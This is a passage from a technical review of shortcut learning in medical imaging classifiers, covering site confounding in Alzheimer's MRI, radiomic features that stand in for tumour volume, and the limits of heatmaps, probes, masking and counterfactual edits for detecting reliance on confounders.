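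In ADNI, diagnosis was partly linked to site. The researchers drew their 990 patient scans from a pool of 1,042, of which 89 came from four sites that supplied no control scans. Of the 2,227 control scans in the pool, 322 came from seven sites that supplied no patient scans. Many other sites supplied far more of one group than the other. If the selected scans kept the pool's mix of sites, guessing the more common diagnosis at each site would be right for about 70% of them. This figure overstates how much site could contribute, because a network cannot identify the site perfectly and some sites scanned only a few people many times. But Souza and colleagues' network could often identify the site from brain shape alone, so matching for age and sex was not enough to rule out site as a shortcut.

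The results on unstripped scans at the 41.25% threshold count against the claim that skull-stripping supplies the decisive cue. The network reached 78% on these scans, which have no stripped outline, compared with 71% on unstripped scans with all their grey levels. At that threshold fluid turns black, which exposes the boundary between tissue and fluid where shrinkage appears. A small network trained on about 1,400 scans may find shrinkage more easily when the image contains less irrelevant detail. Skull-stripping could also help by removing such detail and exposing a real sign, rather than by adding a false one.

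The black-and-white results also show only that a network can classify the scans from the outline alone. Tinauer and colleagues trained a new network for each version of the scans, so the one trained on solid brain shapes had only the outline to learn from. The network trained on skull-stripped scans with grey levels could have reached a similar accuracy using different evidence.

### What the significance tests can support

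To compare two networks, the researchers used the exact McNemar test, which considers only the scans that one network classified correctly and the other did not. If the networks are equally good, each of these scans is equally likely to favour either one. A test set held about 297 scans. Suppose one network alone is right on 25 of them and the other alone is right on 15. Their accuracies differ by 3.4 points, but the p value is about 0.15, even before any correction for the 600 comparisons.

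Among the published comparisons, the smallest difference in accuracy that reached significance was about 10 points, so a test like this would usually miss the average loss of 3.5 points from reducing stripped scans to solid shapes. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that the versions give equal accuracy. To show equality, the researchers would have to choose a margin in advance, such as three points, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within it.

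After correction, 120 of the 600 comparisons were significant. Only 13 of these compared black-and-white stripped scans with ordinary stripped scans. Another 7 involved the unstripped scans at the highest threshold, and the other 100 involved the three remaining unstripped versions. The results therefore conflict more with the abstract's broad statement that accuracy remained stable across preprocessing conditions than with the narrower claim that grey levels add little once the skull is removed.

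Repeated scans make all these p values less reliable. The 1,980 scans came from 360 people, or 5.5 each, so a test set contained only about 54 people. Two scans of one person look alike, and a network will tend to get both right or both wrong, whereas the McNemar test assumes that each scan is independent. A standard correction for the number of scans is

n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of scans per person and ρ is how strongly results for the same person agree. If ρ were 0.8, then 297 scans would carry about as much information as 65 independent ones. Some of the 120 significant differences might then disappear, and the absence of a difference elsewhere would mean even less. Repeating the training 30 times does not solve this, because every run reshuffles the same 360 people.

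### The Austrian scans

The strongest evidence for a shortcut in the strict sense is in the supplement. Tinauer and colleagues tested their networks on 358 scans of patients from an Austrian dementia registry and 401 scans of controls from an Austrian stroke-prevention study, with the same preprocessing. Networks trained on ordinary skull-stripped scans lost almost nine percentage points of accuracy. This removed nearly all their advantage over networks trained on unstripped scans, whose accuracy did not fall. Networks trained on skull-stripped shapes at the two lower thresholds fell to 58% and 52% accuracy, compared with the 53% they would have scored by labelling every scan healthy.

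After skull-stripping, voxel counts differed systematically between the Austrian and ADNI brains. The researchers suggest that this offset caused the drop, and it probably explains some of it. But performance on the unstripped scans at the 27.5% threshold also fell to 52%, although their voxel counts were similar in the two collections. Black-and-white conversion therefore seems to be fragile even without a brain mask. The Austrian patients and controls also came from separate studies, so any difference between the studies' scanners or protocols was tied to the diagnosis in this test too.

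It is also unclear how much of their ability to detect disease the networks had lost. The published AUCs match the average of sensitivity and specificity in every row, so the researchers seem to have calculated them from yes-or-no answers instead of scores. An AUC calculated this way can be low either because the network no longer ranks patients correctly or because its cut-off is in the wrong place. The network for stripped shapes at 27.5% classified about two-thirds of the Austrian scans as diseased, which would fit a misplaced cut-off. If a different mask made healthy Austrian brains look slightly small, resetting the cut-off on local scans might restore much of the accuracy.

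Tinauer and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only on ADNI and one type of MRI, chose the thresholds by hand, and tuned the network for stripped scans with grey levels, which may favour that version. They did not test larger networks, though they expect the same bias there. They accept that shrinkage is informative, but object that preprocessing steered the network towards volume and away from changes in the tissue itself, which might add to the measurements doctors already have. They recommend trying quantitative MRI, in which each voxel records a physical property of the tissue instead of a relative brightness.

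### Radiomic features that measure volume

In tumour imaging, the same dispute concerns radiomic features, which are numerical descriptions of a tumour's shape, brightness and texture. Software calculates hundreds of them inside an outline of the tumour, and researchers combine a few into a "signature" used to predict outcomes such as how long a patient will live. They hope that texture reveals something about the tumour's biology that its size does not.

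*Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development* (2019) found that three of the four features in a radiomic signature correlated strongly with tumour volume. Volume alone had a c-index of 0.64. (The c-index is the chance that, of two patients, the model gives the higher risk to the one who dies first, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The paper concludes that the signature was a surrogate for volume and that brightness and texture did not matter to its predictions.

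The formulas explain how this can happen. bhklab's *Usage Guide*, the documentation for a project that re-tests such signatures, lists one made of energy, compactness and two versions of grey-level non-uniformity. Energy is the sum of the squared brightness of every voxel:

E = Σ xᵢ² = N × (average of x²)

where N is the number of voxels. A tumour twice as wide has eight times the volume, so it has eight times the energy even if its tissue is identical. Grey-level non-uniformity is described as a texture feature. It counts runs of neighbouring voxels with equal brightness and is

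G = Σ rᵢ² / R = R × Σ pᵢ²

where rᵢ is the number of runs at brightness i, R is the total number of runs and pᵢ is rᵢ/R. If the texture stays the same, the shares pᵢ stay the same too, but a larger tumour contains more runs, so G still grows. Compactness is the only one of the four that describes shape directly.

Researchers can test for this by keeping the tumour's outline, randomly shuffling the brightness values of the voxels inside it, and recalculating the features. This destroys the texture but leaves the volume unchanged. If the signature predicts survival equally well from shuffled tumours, the arrangement of the voxels contributed nothing. *A multicenter study on radiomic features from T2-weighted images* (2020) describes an earlier experiment of this kind, in which all three of a signature's non-shape features turned out to capture volume. READII, the package that makes shuffled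 images for bhklab's project, can shuffle the whole image, only the tumour, or only its surroundings, according to ecosyste.ms' *READII*. Shuffling the surroundings is useful for foundation models, which often receive a block of tissue larger than the tumour.

A signature that still performs well after shuffling may depend on average brightness rather than volume, because shuffling within the tumour changes neither. To distinguish between them, researchers would need a second control that replaces the brightness values, or a direct comparison with volume.

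Volume confounding probably affects more than one signature. In *Machine learning helps identifying volume-confounding effects in radiomics*, Traverso, Kazmierski and colleagues used clustering to look for it among 841 features from lung and head-and-neck cancers. Public data now make larger re-tests possible. bhklab's *Data Sources* lists a lung CT collection of 422 patients and two head-and-neck collections of 137 and 3,346.

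The main reason not to call tumour size spurious is that doctors already use it. *LUCQUE* (2026), a lung-screening dataset, counts nodules above 34, 113, 268 and 1,767 mm³ (spheres 4, 6, 8 and 15 mm wide), the thresholds a standard reporting system uses to grade risk. A signature that measures volume should therefore keep working at most hospitals.

A "texture" score that only reflects tumour size does harm when a doctor treats it as new evidence. Suppose a large tumour doubles the odds of death within two years. A doctor who has already allowed for size might see a high-risk score and wrongly double the odds again.

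### Size in a lung CT benchmark

In *Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography*, Neukirch, Maurer and Strodthoff (2026) compared radiomic features with features from three pretrained networks, two of them trained on radiology images. They trained classifiers on 338 lung cancer patients, then tested them on 84 others from the same collection and 211 from a second one. Each method's main score was the lower of its two test results.

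One task was to tell whether a tumour was larger than 39,039 mm³, about the volume of a sphere 42 mm wide. The researchers calculated the correct answers from the same tumour outlines that radiomics receives as input, so a radiomic classifier was practically given the answer. They therefore excluded this task from their overall ranking.

They also gave the pretrained networks different parts of the scan: the whole image, the lungs or the outlined tumour. The gap in AUC between the best and worst input averaged 0.42 for tumour volume, 0.18 for tumour stage, 0.09 for two-year survival and 0.07 for cell type. One would expect this order if the outline helped mainly by revealing size, because stage is partly defined by size. But an outline also directs the network to the tumour and away from irrelevant tissue, so the pattern is only suggestive.

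The benchmark's results do not establish how much of the survival prediction comes from volume. Neukirch and colleagues report c-indices between 0.60 and 0.73 for published survival models on these two collections. *Vulnerabilities of radiomic signature development* found a c-index of 0.64 for volume alone, which is within that range. The comparison is rough because the patients may differ, but a survival model with a c-index of 0.65 needs a volume-only baseline before anyone can conclude that it uses texture.

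*Multi-institutional Prognostic Modeling in Head and Neck Cancer* compared models by how strongly their predictions correlated with tumour volume. The best models had weak but non-zero correlations, and models with stronger correlations performed worse. Two models that used volume as an input still had correlations below 0.5 because they also used information from medical records.

### Criteria for calling anatomy a shortcut

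In some cases, the cause of a feature shows whether it is a shortcut. A cue that comes from the hospital or the software is a shortcut even if it looks like anatomy. A torn liver is a less obvious shortcut for detecting bowel injury. The accident causes both injuries, so the cue misleads whenever the liver is torn and the bowel is intact. Tumour volume is different because the cancer itself produces it. Cause does not give a clear answer for the brain outline, because the same edge can reflect both brain shrinkage and masking errors.

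In such cases, stability across sites and processing software is more informative. A sign of disease should remain when the masking program changes, and the network's use of the outline has not yet passed that test. Replication within one dataset is not enough. *CONFIRM* (2026), a system that vets claims from automated brain-imaging studies, withheld the claim that the ventricles are larger in older people, although it had replicated in a separate part of the same dataset. Four versions of the measuring software had processed the scans, and the version was associated with age, so a change of software could have produced part of the effect, even though the claim agrees with what is known about ageing.

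Agreement between feature-selection methods does not rule out a shortcut either. *How Robust Are Prognostic Radiomic Features?* (2026) applied three such methods to pooled scans of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. All three selected the patient's age, a known predictor of survival, but they also consistently selected the maximum brightness of the T2 image, which is not specific to the tumour and may stand in for the cohort or scanner. Volume can also make a feature look more reliable than it is. *A multicenter study on radiomic features from T2-weighted images* used pelvic-phantom experiments to look for features that were stable only because they followed shape, and marked for exclusion those that also stayed the same after shuffling.

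Comparing the model with a simple measurement answers a different question, which is whether the model is worth having. If V is volume, s is the model's score and y is the outcome, the score adds nothing when

p(y | V) = p(y | V, s)

Researchers can fit one model to volume and another to volume plus the score, then compare them on new patients. *Non-invasive Liver Fibrosis Screening on CT Images using Radiomics* (2022) made a similar comparison, training one model only on the volume of the outlined region and another only on pixel spacing. Volume had some predictive value, but the full set of features had significantly more.

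Researchers can also give the model tumour volume as an explicit input. *Noninvasive H3 K27M screening in pediatric diffuse midline glioma using radiomics* (2026), which predicts a mutation in children's brain tumours, did so because growth may differ with the tumour's biology. When features of different types were strongly correlated, it removed texture features before shape features, so a texture feature that only duplicated volume would tend to be removed.

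The heavy-drinking experiment by Pfeuffer and colleagues suggests that this approach can work better than removing the variable. Refitting the last layer with age as an extra input, then averaging each prediction over the range of ages, recovered more of the lost AUC than any other method tested. Methods that removed age from the trained features or predictions recovered only a small part of it.

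By these criteria, a signature that only repeats tumour volume is redundant, but it is strictly a shortcut only if the link between volume and outcome breaks down where doctors use the signature. The skull-stripped brain outline fits the definition better, because performance fell in Austria, but the evidence does not yet distinguish real shrinkage from unstable measurement. Tinauer and colleagues plotted voxel counts for patients and controls but did not train a classifier on them. A simple classifier using total brain, ventricle and hippocampus volumes from the same 360 people would show whether the network's 82% exceeds what volumetry provides. Repeating the experiment with several masking programs, and with patients and controls matched by site, would show how much of the outline's value comes from the disease.

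## What heatmaps, probes and masking can show about a model's reliance

A hospital that buys a finished model usually cannot retrain it or re-sort its training scans, so it cannot repeat most of the experiments described so far. It can still examine the model with an attribution map (a heatmap that assigns each voxel a share of the model's decision), a probe, a masked scan or a counterfactual edit. Each method can point to a shortcut, but can also raise a false alarm or miss a real one.

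### Attribution maps

The simplest attribution map uses gradients. Software calculates how much the disease score f would change if voxel xᵢ became slightly brighter, and one backward pass through the network gives this figure for every voxel. But a network that is already certain may barely respond to small changes. A refinement called integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient along a path from a blank image b to the real image x:

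Aᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the path)

The values for all voxels then add up to f(x) − f(b), the whole difference in score between the two images.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [aᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ + ε)] Rⱼ

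where a is an input's activation, w is its weight and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. If two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to a unit, they receive about 75% and 25% of its relevance.

If heatmaps were reliable, a bright patch on the scanner table would show that the model had used the table. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this in *Feature salience* (2026) with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the data: one with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, one with it on half of each, and one without it. The first network's AUC fell from 0.92 on test images with the same 80/20 split to 0.79 on balanced ones, which shows that it had learned a shortcut. Its maps should therefore have given the watermark much more importance than the other networks' maps did.

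All five attribution methods tested gave the watermarked area about twice the image's average importance, even for networks that had never seen a watermark in training. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance. Whether the watermark had predicted the class in training or had appeared equally in both classes explained at most 3%. An edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, produced similar pictures. Clark and colleagues conclude that attribution maps mainly reflect salience (how much a structure stands out in the image) rather than how useful the structure is for the task.

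The formulas suggest one reason. For a purely linear model, when the blank image is black, integrated gradients and relevance propagation both reduce to wᵢxᵢ, the weight times the brightness. A bright voxel then gets more importance than a dim one with the same weight. When the researchers reversed the coding so that bright pixels had low values, three of the five methods mostly gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Integrated gradients that start at a black image give no importance to a voxel with the value zero, so the map would leave the background of a skull-stripped scan blank even if the network used the background's extent to measure the brain. Salience might also explain why Tinauer and colleagues' maps highlighted tissue boundaries, where an edge filter would respond too.

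These results come from small photographs, one type of network and default settings, so the 3% figure may not apply to CT or MRI volumes. The maps also used absolute values, which hide whether a region raised or lowered the score, so signed maps might separate the networks better. Still, the experiment shows that a highlighted region is weak evidence of a shortcut unless the same region is less prominent in a comparison model.

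Some researchers make that comparison numerically. Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, argue that people cannot judge maps by eye when the cue is something like sex in a brain MRI, which clinicians cannot reliably see. They correlate region rankings from different models, as in the Alzheimer's study by the same group, and some of their measures are partial correlations, which give the agreement between two rankings that remains after accounting for a third:

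r₁₂.₃ = (r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

If a diagnostic model's ranking of regions correlates at 0.7 with a sex classifier's, and both correlate at 0.8 with the ranking from a model trained on balanced data, the partial correlation between the first two, controlling for the third, is only 0.17. Most of their apparent agreement therefore comes from regions that all three models highlight. This comparison should remove much of the effect of salience, but it requires a balanced model, which a hospital may not have.

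### Several cues in one place, or one cue everywhere

An attribution map gives each voxel one number, so it cannot show which property of the voxel mattered. If the map highlights the hippocampus, the network may have used its size, its brightness or the scanner noise inside it.

Sourget and colleagues found an example in models that detect glaucoma from photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors compare the optic cup with the optic disc that surrounds it, because the size of the disc alone does not indicate the disease. The heatmaps highlighted the disc, but they could not have distinguished a model that used the cup from one that used the size of the visible area. When the researchers gave a model only the disc region and slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images, its AUC reached 1.0 because it was responding to that difference in size. Because this model was trained on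 cut-out discs, the result does not prove that a model trained on whole photographs uses disc size.

A cue that covers the whole scan is also hard to see on a heatmap. Suppose scanner noise supplies 60% of a score, spread evenly over 5.7 million voxels, and a tumour of 500 voxels supplies the other 40%. The average tumour voxel then contributes about 7,600 times as much to the score as the noise in any one voxel. The heatmap would show a bright tumour on a dark background, even though the model relied more on scanner noise.

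A model can also use a confounder legitimately. If a watermark covers part of a dog's face, a network may need to recognise the watermark to subtract it. Statisticians call a variable a suppressor if it carries no information about the answer but helps correct a variable that does. An MRI network could similarly use a scanner's characteristic noise to correct the brightness of the tissue. Even a perfect map of what the model used would not distinguish this correction from a shortcut.

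### Information that a model holds but does not use

*Identifying Biases in a Multicenter MRI Database for Parkinson's Disease Classification* describes the usual way to probe a finished classifier. The researchers froze every layer of a Parkinson's network except the last, then replaced that layer with one trained to predict confounders, including sex. If the new layer predicts a confounder well on new scans, the network's features contain information about it.

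Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *ShortKit-ML*, combined probes with other detectors in a software package of more than 20 methods. It looks for cases where

I(E; A | Y) > 0

The features E still carry information about an attribute A, such as sex, among patients with the same diagnosis Y. Holding the diagnosis fixed matters because features that detect a disease more common in men will also partly predict sex.

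Thirteen of the methods were tested on features from two collections of chest radiographs, not on CT or MRI. For sex, 5 to 8 of the 13 methods gave a positive result, depending on the network and collection. But three methods also gave a positive result every time on random features that contained no attribute. Without those three, 2 to 5 of the remaining 10 methods gave a positive result.

Requiring several detection methods to agree can miss information that a single probe detects almost perfectly. In the tests on artificial features, requiring agreement from at least 7 of 12 methods eliminated false alarms. But no attribute reached that threshold in the full set of patients from MIMIC-CXR, one of the radiograph collections, even though a probe on one network's features from that collection identified sex with an F1 score of 0.99.

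Cajas and colleagues also report that the probes missed race while other methods detected it, and they suggest that the features encode race in a way that a simple probe cannot read. Their evidence for this is weak. Five methods detected race in the same network's MIMIC-CXR features, but three of them always give a positive result, and a fourth gave one on random data with 512 features, fewer than the 768 here. Only one clustering method remains as evidence. Networks in other studies have recognised race from X-rays, so the information may well be present in these features too.

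A successful probe still does not show that the diagnosis depends on the information it finds. Suppose the last layer calculates the disease score as w · z, where z is the list of features, and a scanner probe calculates u · z. If w and u are at right angles, moving the features along u does not change the disease score. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2026) compares weights in this way. To test the method, the researchers first created a shortcut on purpose, which it detected. They then applied it to a network that predicts premature birth from ultrasound. The features contained information about the scanner, but the classifier's weights were largely unrelated to it and strongly related to medically relevant measurements such as cervical length.

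This is better evidence than a probe alone, but the diagnosis can still depend on the scanner when the two sets of weights are at right angles. Suppose the diagnosis uses one feature and the scanner probe uses another. If changing the scanner alters both features, the diagnosis will change too. The scanner's effect may also have entered the diagnostic feature in an earlier layer. *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025) found spurious information in several parts of a network, not only in the last layer. In convolutional networks, some units encoded only the spurious cue and others encoded both the cue and the real object. Switching off the units that encode both would also remove useful information.

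### Why a failed probe does not clear a model

A probe can fail to detect scanner information because it is too simple. Suppose two features are both high or both low on scans from one machine, while exactly one of them is high on scans from another. A linear probe, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a cut-off, can classify at most three of these four patterns correctly, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75% if the patterns are equally common. A small nonlinear network could identify the machine every time. Probes can also fail because they were trained on too few scans or read the wrong layer.

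In the SimBA experiment, a 12-point gap in true positive rate remained after unlearning had reduced the confounder classifier to chance. To show that the information is gone, researchers should therefore at least train several new probes on the final features, including nonlinear ones. Even then, the probes would show only how much those particular classifiers can recover.

### Masking chest and eye images

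Researchers mask part of an image and measure how performance changes. They can train a new model on masked images to find out whether the remaining pixels predict the diagnosis. They can also mask the images given to an existing model to test whether it relies on the masked part, but its performance may change simply because the masked images are unlike those it was trained on.

Using 93,203 chest radiographs, Sourget and colleagues trained and tested networks on images with a box covering the lungs. The AUC was at least 0.74 for each of five conditions. A simple model that used only birth year, sex and the direction of the X-rays did worse than the networks on every condition, with AUCs between 0.60 and 0.77. A radiology resident who examined images without lungs found only 2 of 35 cases. The rest of the image therefore contained predictive information that the resident could not readily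 use.

Some of that information is relevant to the diagnosis. One of the five conditions was an enlarged heart, which lies mostly outside the lungs, and fluid around the lungs can extend beyond a mask. As with skull-stripping, the edge of the mask can also reveal the shape of what it hides, so the researchers used a box as well as an exact outline. The size of the box still varies with the lungs, however. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (Erukude, 2024) describes a stricter version in which the network receives only a small patch of blank background. In CT, a patch of air beside the patient could serve, but its noise would still depend partly on the patient's size.

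In the test on existing models, networks trained on complete radiographs did better on images without lungs than on images that showed only the lungs. This fits a shortcut, but the networks may also have done poorly on the lungs-only images partly because those images were less familiar. The same study measured how similar the network's features were for masked and complete images, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.90 without the lungs and 0.76 with only the lungs.

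The results were more reassuring for the eye photographs, where the AUC was 0.58 for a model trained and tested without the optic disc and 0.78 for one that received only the disc. But masking could not show whether the model used disc size, the suspected shortcut, because the real sign is also in the disc. Masking alone would have suggested that the model was sound.

### Removing slices from lung CT

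*Virtual-Eyes* masked CT volumes by removing whole slices. Its software finds voxels with the brightness of lung tissue, keeps the longest unbroken run of slices that contain enough of them, and discards the neck and abdomen. It also clips brightness values and rejects short scans. The researchers tested cancer prediction on 153 patients from a US screening trial, 36 of whom had lung cancer.

| Model | How the researchers used it | AUC, original scans | AUC, trimmed scans |
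|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO, average slice score | General model with a newly trained classifier | 0.646 | 0.683 |
| RAD-DINO, highest slice score | General model with a newly trained classifier | 0.619 | 0.735 |
| Sybil | Specialist model, not retrained | 0.886 | 0.837 |
| ResNet-18 | Specialist model trained on slices | 0.571 | 0.596 |

The paper suggests that trimming helps a general model by directing it to the lungs, and harms specialist models that had learned to use surroundings such as the scanner table. The ResNet-18 results contradict this. The paper describes a collapse in that model's performance, but its AUC rose slightly with trimming and was close to chance both before and after.

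Sybil detected 26 of the 36 cancers on the original scans and 20 on the trimmed ones. It correctly cleared 101 of the 117 other patients on the original scans and 106 on the trimmed ones. Sybil may have used a cue outside the lungs. But it reads a whole volume, and its developers trained it on untrimmed scans, so a volume that begins and ends abruptly at the lungs could lower its scores even if the missing slices had never predicted cancer.

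There are other explanations. The software drops slices in which lung tissue covers too little of the image, so it could have removed a tumour near the top or bottom of a lung, although the researchers chose the thresholds to preserve the whole lung. Sybil's developers also used scans from the same screening trial. If some of the test patients were in Sybil's training data, the model may have partly memorised their original scans. With only 36 cancers, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.04, although the comparison between the AUCs is more precise because both come from the same patients.

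RAD-DINO's improvement can also be explained without a shortcut. A neck slice cannot show a lung tumour, so including it in an average dilutes the useful scores, and including it in a maximum adds another chance of a false alarm. RAD-DINO also had a new classifier trained on its features, while Sybil ran unchanged, so the comparison between general and specialist models is confounded by this difference in training.

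Three further tests could separate these explanations:

- Train a classifier on only the discarded slices. If it cannot predict cancer, those slices probably contain no shortcut for Sybil to use.
- Replace each patient's neck and abdomen with those of a randomly chosen patient. This keeps the usual length and order of the scan but breaks any link between the surroundings and cancer. The joins would be unnatural, so the researchers should also swap slices between patients with the same diagnosis as a control.
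- Retrain Sybil on trimmed scans. If its AUC returned to 0.886, the original drop would most likely have come from the unfamiliar format.

### Counterfactual removal of site and sex

Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, tested a Parkinson's disease classifier with counterfactual edits, which are meant to change only the confounder. They used T1-weighted MRI (a standard anatomical scan) from 835 people at nine sites, 426 of whom had the disease. They trained a generative model to remove either site or sex from the activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer, then measured the AUC again.

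Removing site lowered the AUC from 0.74 to 0.65, a loss of more than a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing. Removing sex changed the AUC by only 0.004. Vigneshwaran and colleagues conclude that the classifier used site as a shortcut and did not use sex. They edited activations rather than scans, so the experiment produced no altered brain volumes that a radiologist could inspect. MIDAS's *Parkinson’s Classification and the Hidden Traps of Multi-Site Data* describes a related method that changes the site and then reconstructs the image, so a radiologist could inspect the result.

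This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because it measures the effect on the diagnosis. The result for sex is a partial control, since removing sex should also have lowered the AUC if any edit to the activations would do so. But site has nine values and sex has two, so removing site may require a larger change. A better control would remove a made-up variable with nine values, or change the activations in random directions by the same amount as removing site does.

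The harder problem is whether the edit removed only site. A causal model usually makes a counterfactual in three steps. It infers what is particular to the individual, changes the chosen variable, and then recalculates the result. In a simple linear version, an activation is

a = site effect + disease effect + individual remainder

Suppose a is 5, made up of a site effect of 2, a disease effect of 1 and a remainder of 2. Removing the site effect leaves 3. If patients at that site also have more advanced disease, which adds 0.5, and the model has no variable for severity, it may estimate the site effect as 2.5 and remove part of the disease effect too. The AUC would then fall even if the classifier had never used scanner information. Wachinger (2021) similarly warns that harmonisation, which adjusts features to remove differences between datasets, can easily remove relevant information about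 the person.

A tiny change in AUC is also weaker evidence that a model doesn't rely on a feature than it looks. AUC depends only on how the patients rank, so many individual scores could change without changing it. A classifier could also use sex without improving its AUC if sex was not linked to Parkinson's disease in the test data. The change in each patient's score would be more informative.

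### Checking that an edit changed only one thing

*To do(x) or not to do(x)* tested edits to images of handwritten digits whose causal structure was known. The researchers trained 12 generative models, changed one variable at a time, and measured the other variables in the resulting images. Models that followed the correct causal graph changed the variables that should respond and left the causes of the edited variable alone. Other models missed necessary changes or altered a cause. The researchers could check this because they had defined how the images were made, which they point out is impossible with real medical data.

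What an edit should change therefore depends on the confounder. Changing a scan's site should not change the size of the ventricles. An edit that made the patient older but left the ventricles untouched would be wrong, even though it changed less of the image, because ventricle size should change with age.

When the cue is a visible object, researchers can limit the edit to one area. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, used a generative model with an automatic mask to add or remove cues such as pacemakers while preserving the rest of a two-dimensional image. A mask cannot limit changes in scanner noise or head size to one area. Whole volumes are also much harder to generate. The brain images in *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) were 192 × 192 pixels, so a SimBA volume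 has about 150 times as many values.

Real scans allow some partial checks. Editing a scan to match its own site should change nothing, and editing it to match another site and then back should recover the original. Separate software can measure whether brain volumes and tissue contrast stayed the same. The best check compares the edited image with a real image of the same person from the target kernel or site. In CT, researchers can reconstruct one scan with both a soft and a sharp kernel. For MRI, they could scan the same volunteers at two sites within a few days.

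### Combinations that would be convincing

When editing or masking a scan changes a model's disease score, the main alternative to a shortcut is that the altered scan is unlike the scans used in training. Researchers can separate these explanations by training two models on data with opposite links between site and disease. In one training set, most of the patients would come from site A and most of the healthy people from site B, and in the other this would be reversed. The researchers would then edit the same site B test scans to look like site A scans and give them to both models. A shortcut should raise the disease score in the first model and lower it in the second, whereas damage from the edit should tend to move both scores in the same direction. If the log odds changed by +1.1 and −0.7, the part that reverses would be (1.1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.9 and the shared part would be (1.1 − 0.7)/2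 = 0.2, so most of the effect would come from the shortcut.

This result would be convincing if the edit also passed the checks on real pairs and the first model did worse on an inverted test set. The edit would connect the score to the site, and the test set would show that the reliance causes errors in real patients. Achara and colleagues combined region rankings with deliberately sorted training sets, which is one part of this design, but they did not edit any scans.

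A hospital with a finished model cannot train the opposite pair of models. Its best option is to run the model on real pairs of images, such as two reconstructions of the same CT scan, and check whether the score moves in the direction the training data would predict. To know that direction, the hospital would need the developer to disclose how the kernel or scanner was linked to the diagnosis in those data. A heatmap or probe can help the hospital decide which pairs to collect, but adds little once it has measured the change in score.

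Researchers need a different combination of evidence to claim that a model does not use a confounder. They should first run the same test on a model trained to use that confounder, because a negative result is informative only if the test can detect a known shortcut. They should then show that any change in the original model's score stays within a margin set in advance, both on average and in the patient groups where the confounder and the diagnosis rarely occur together.
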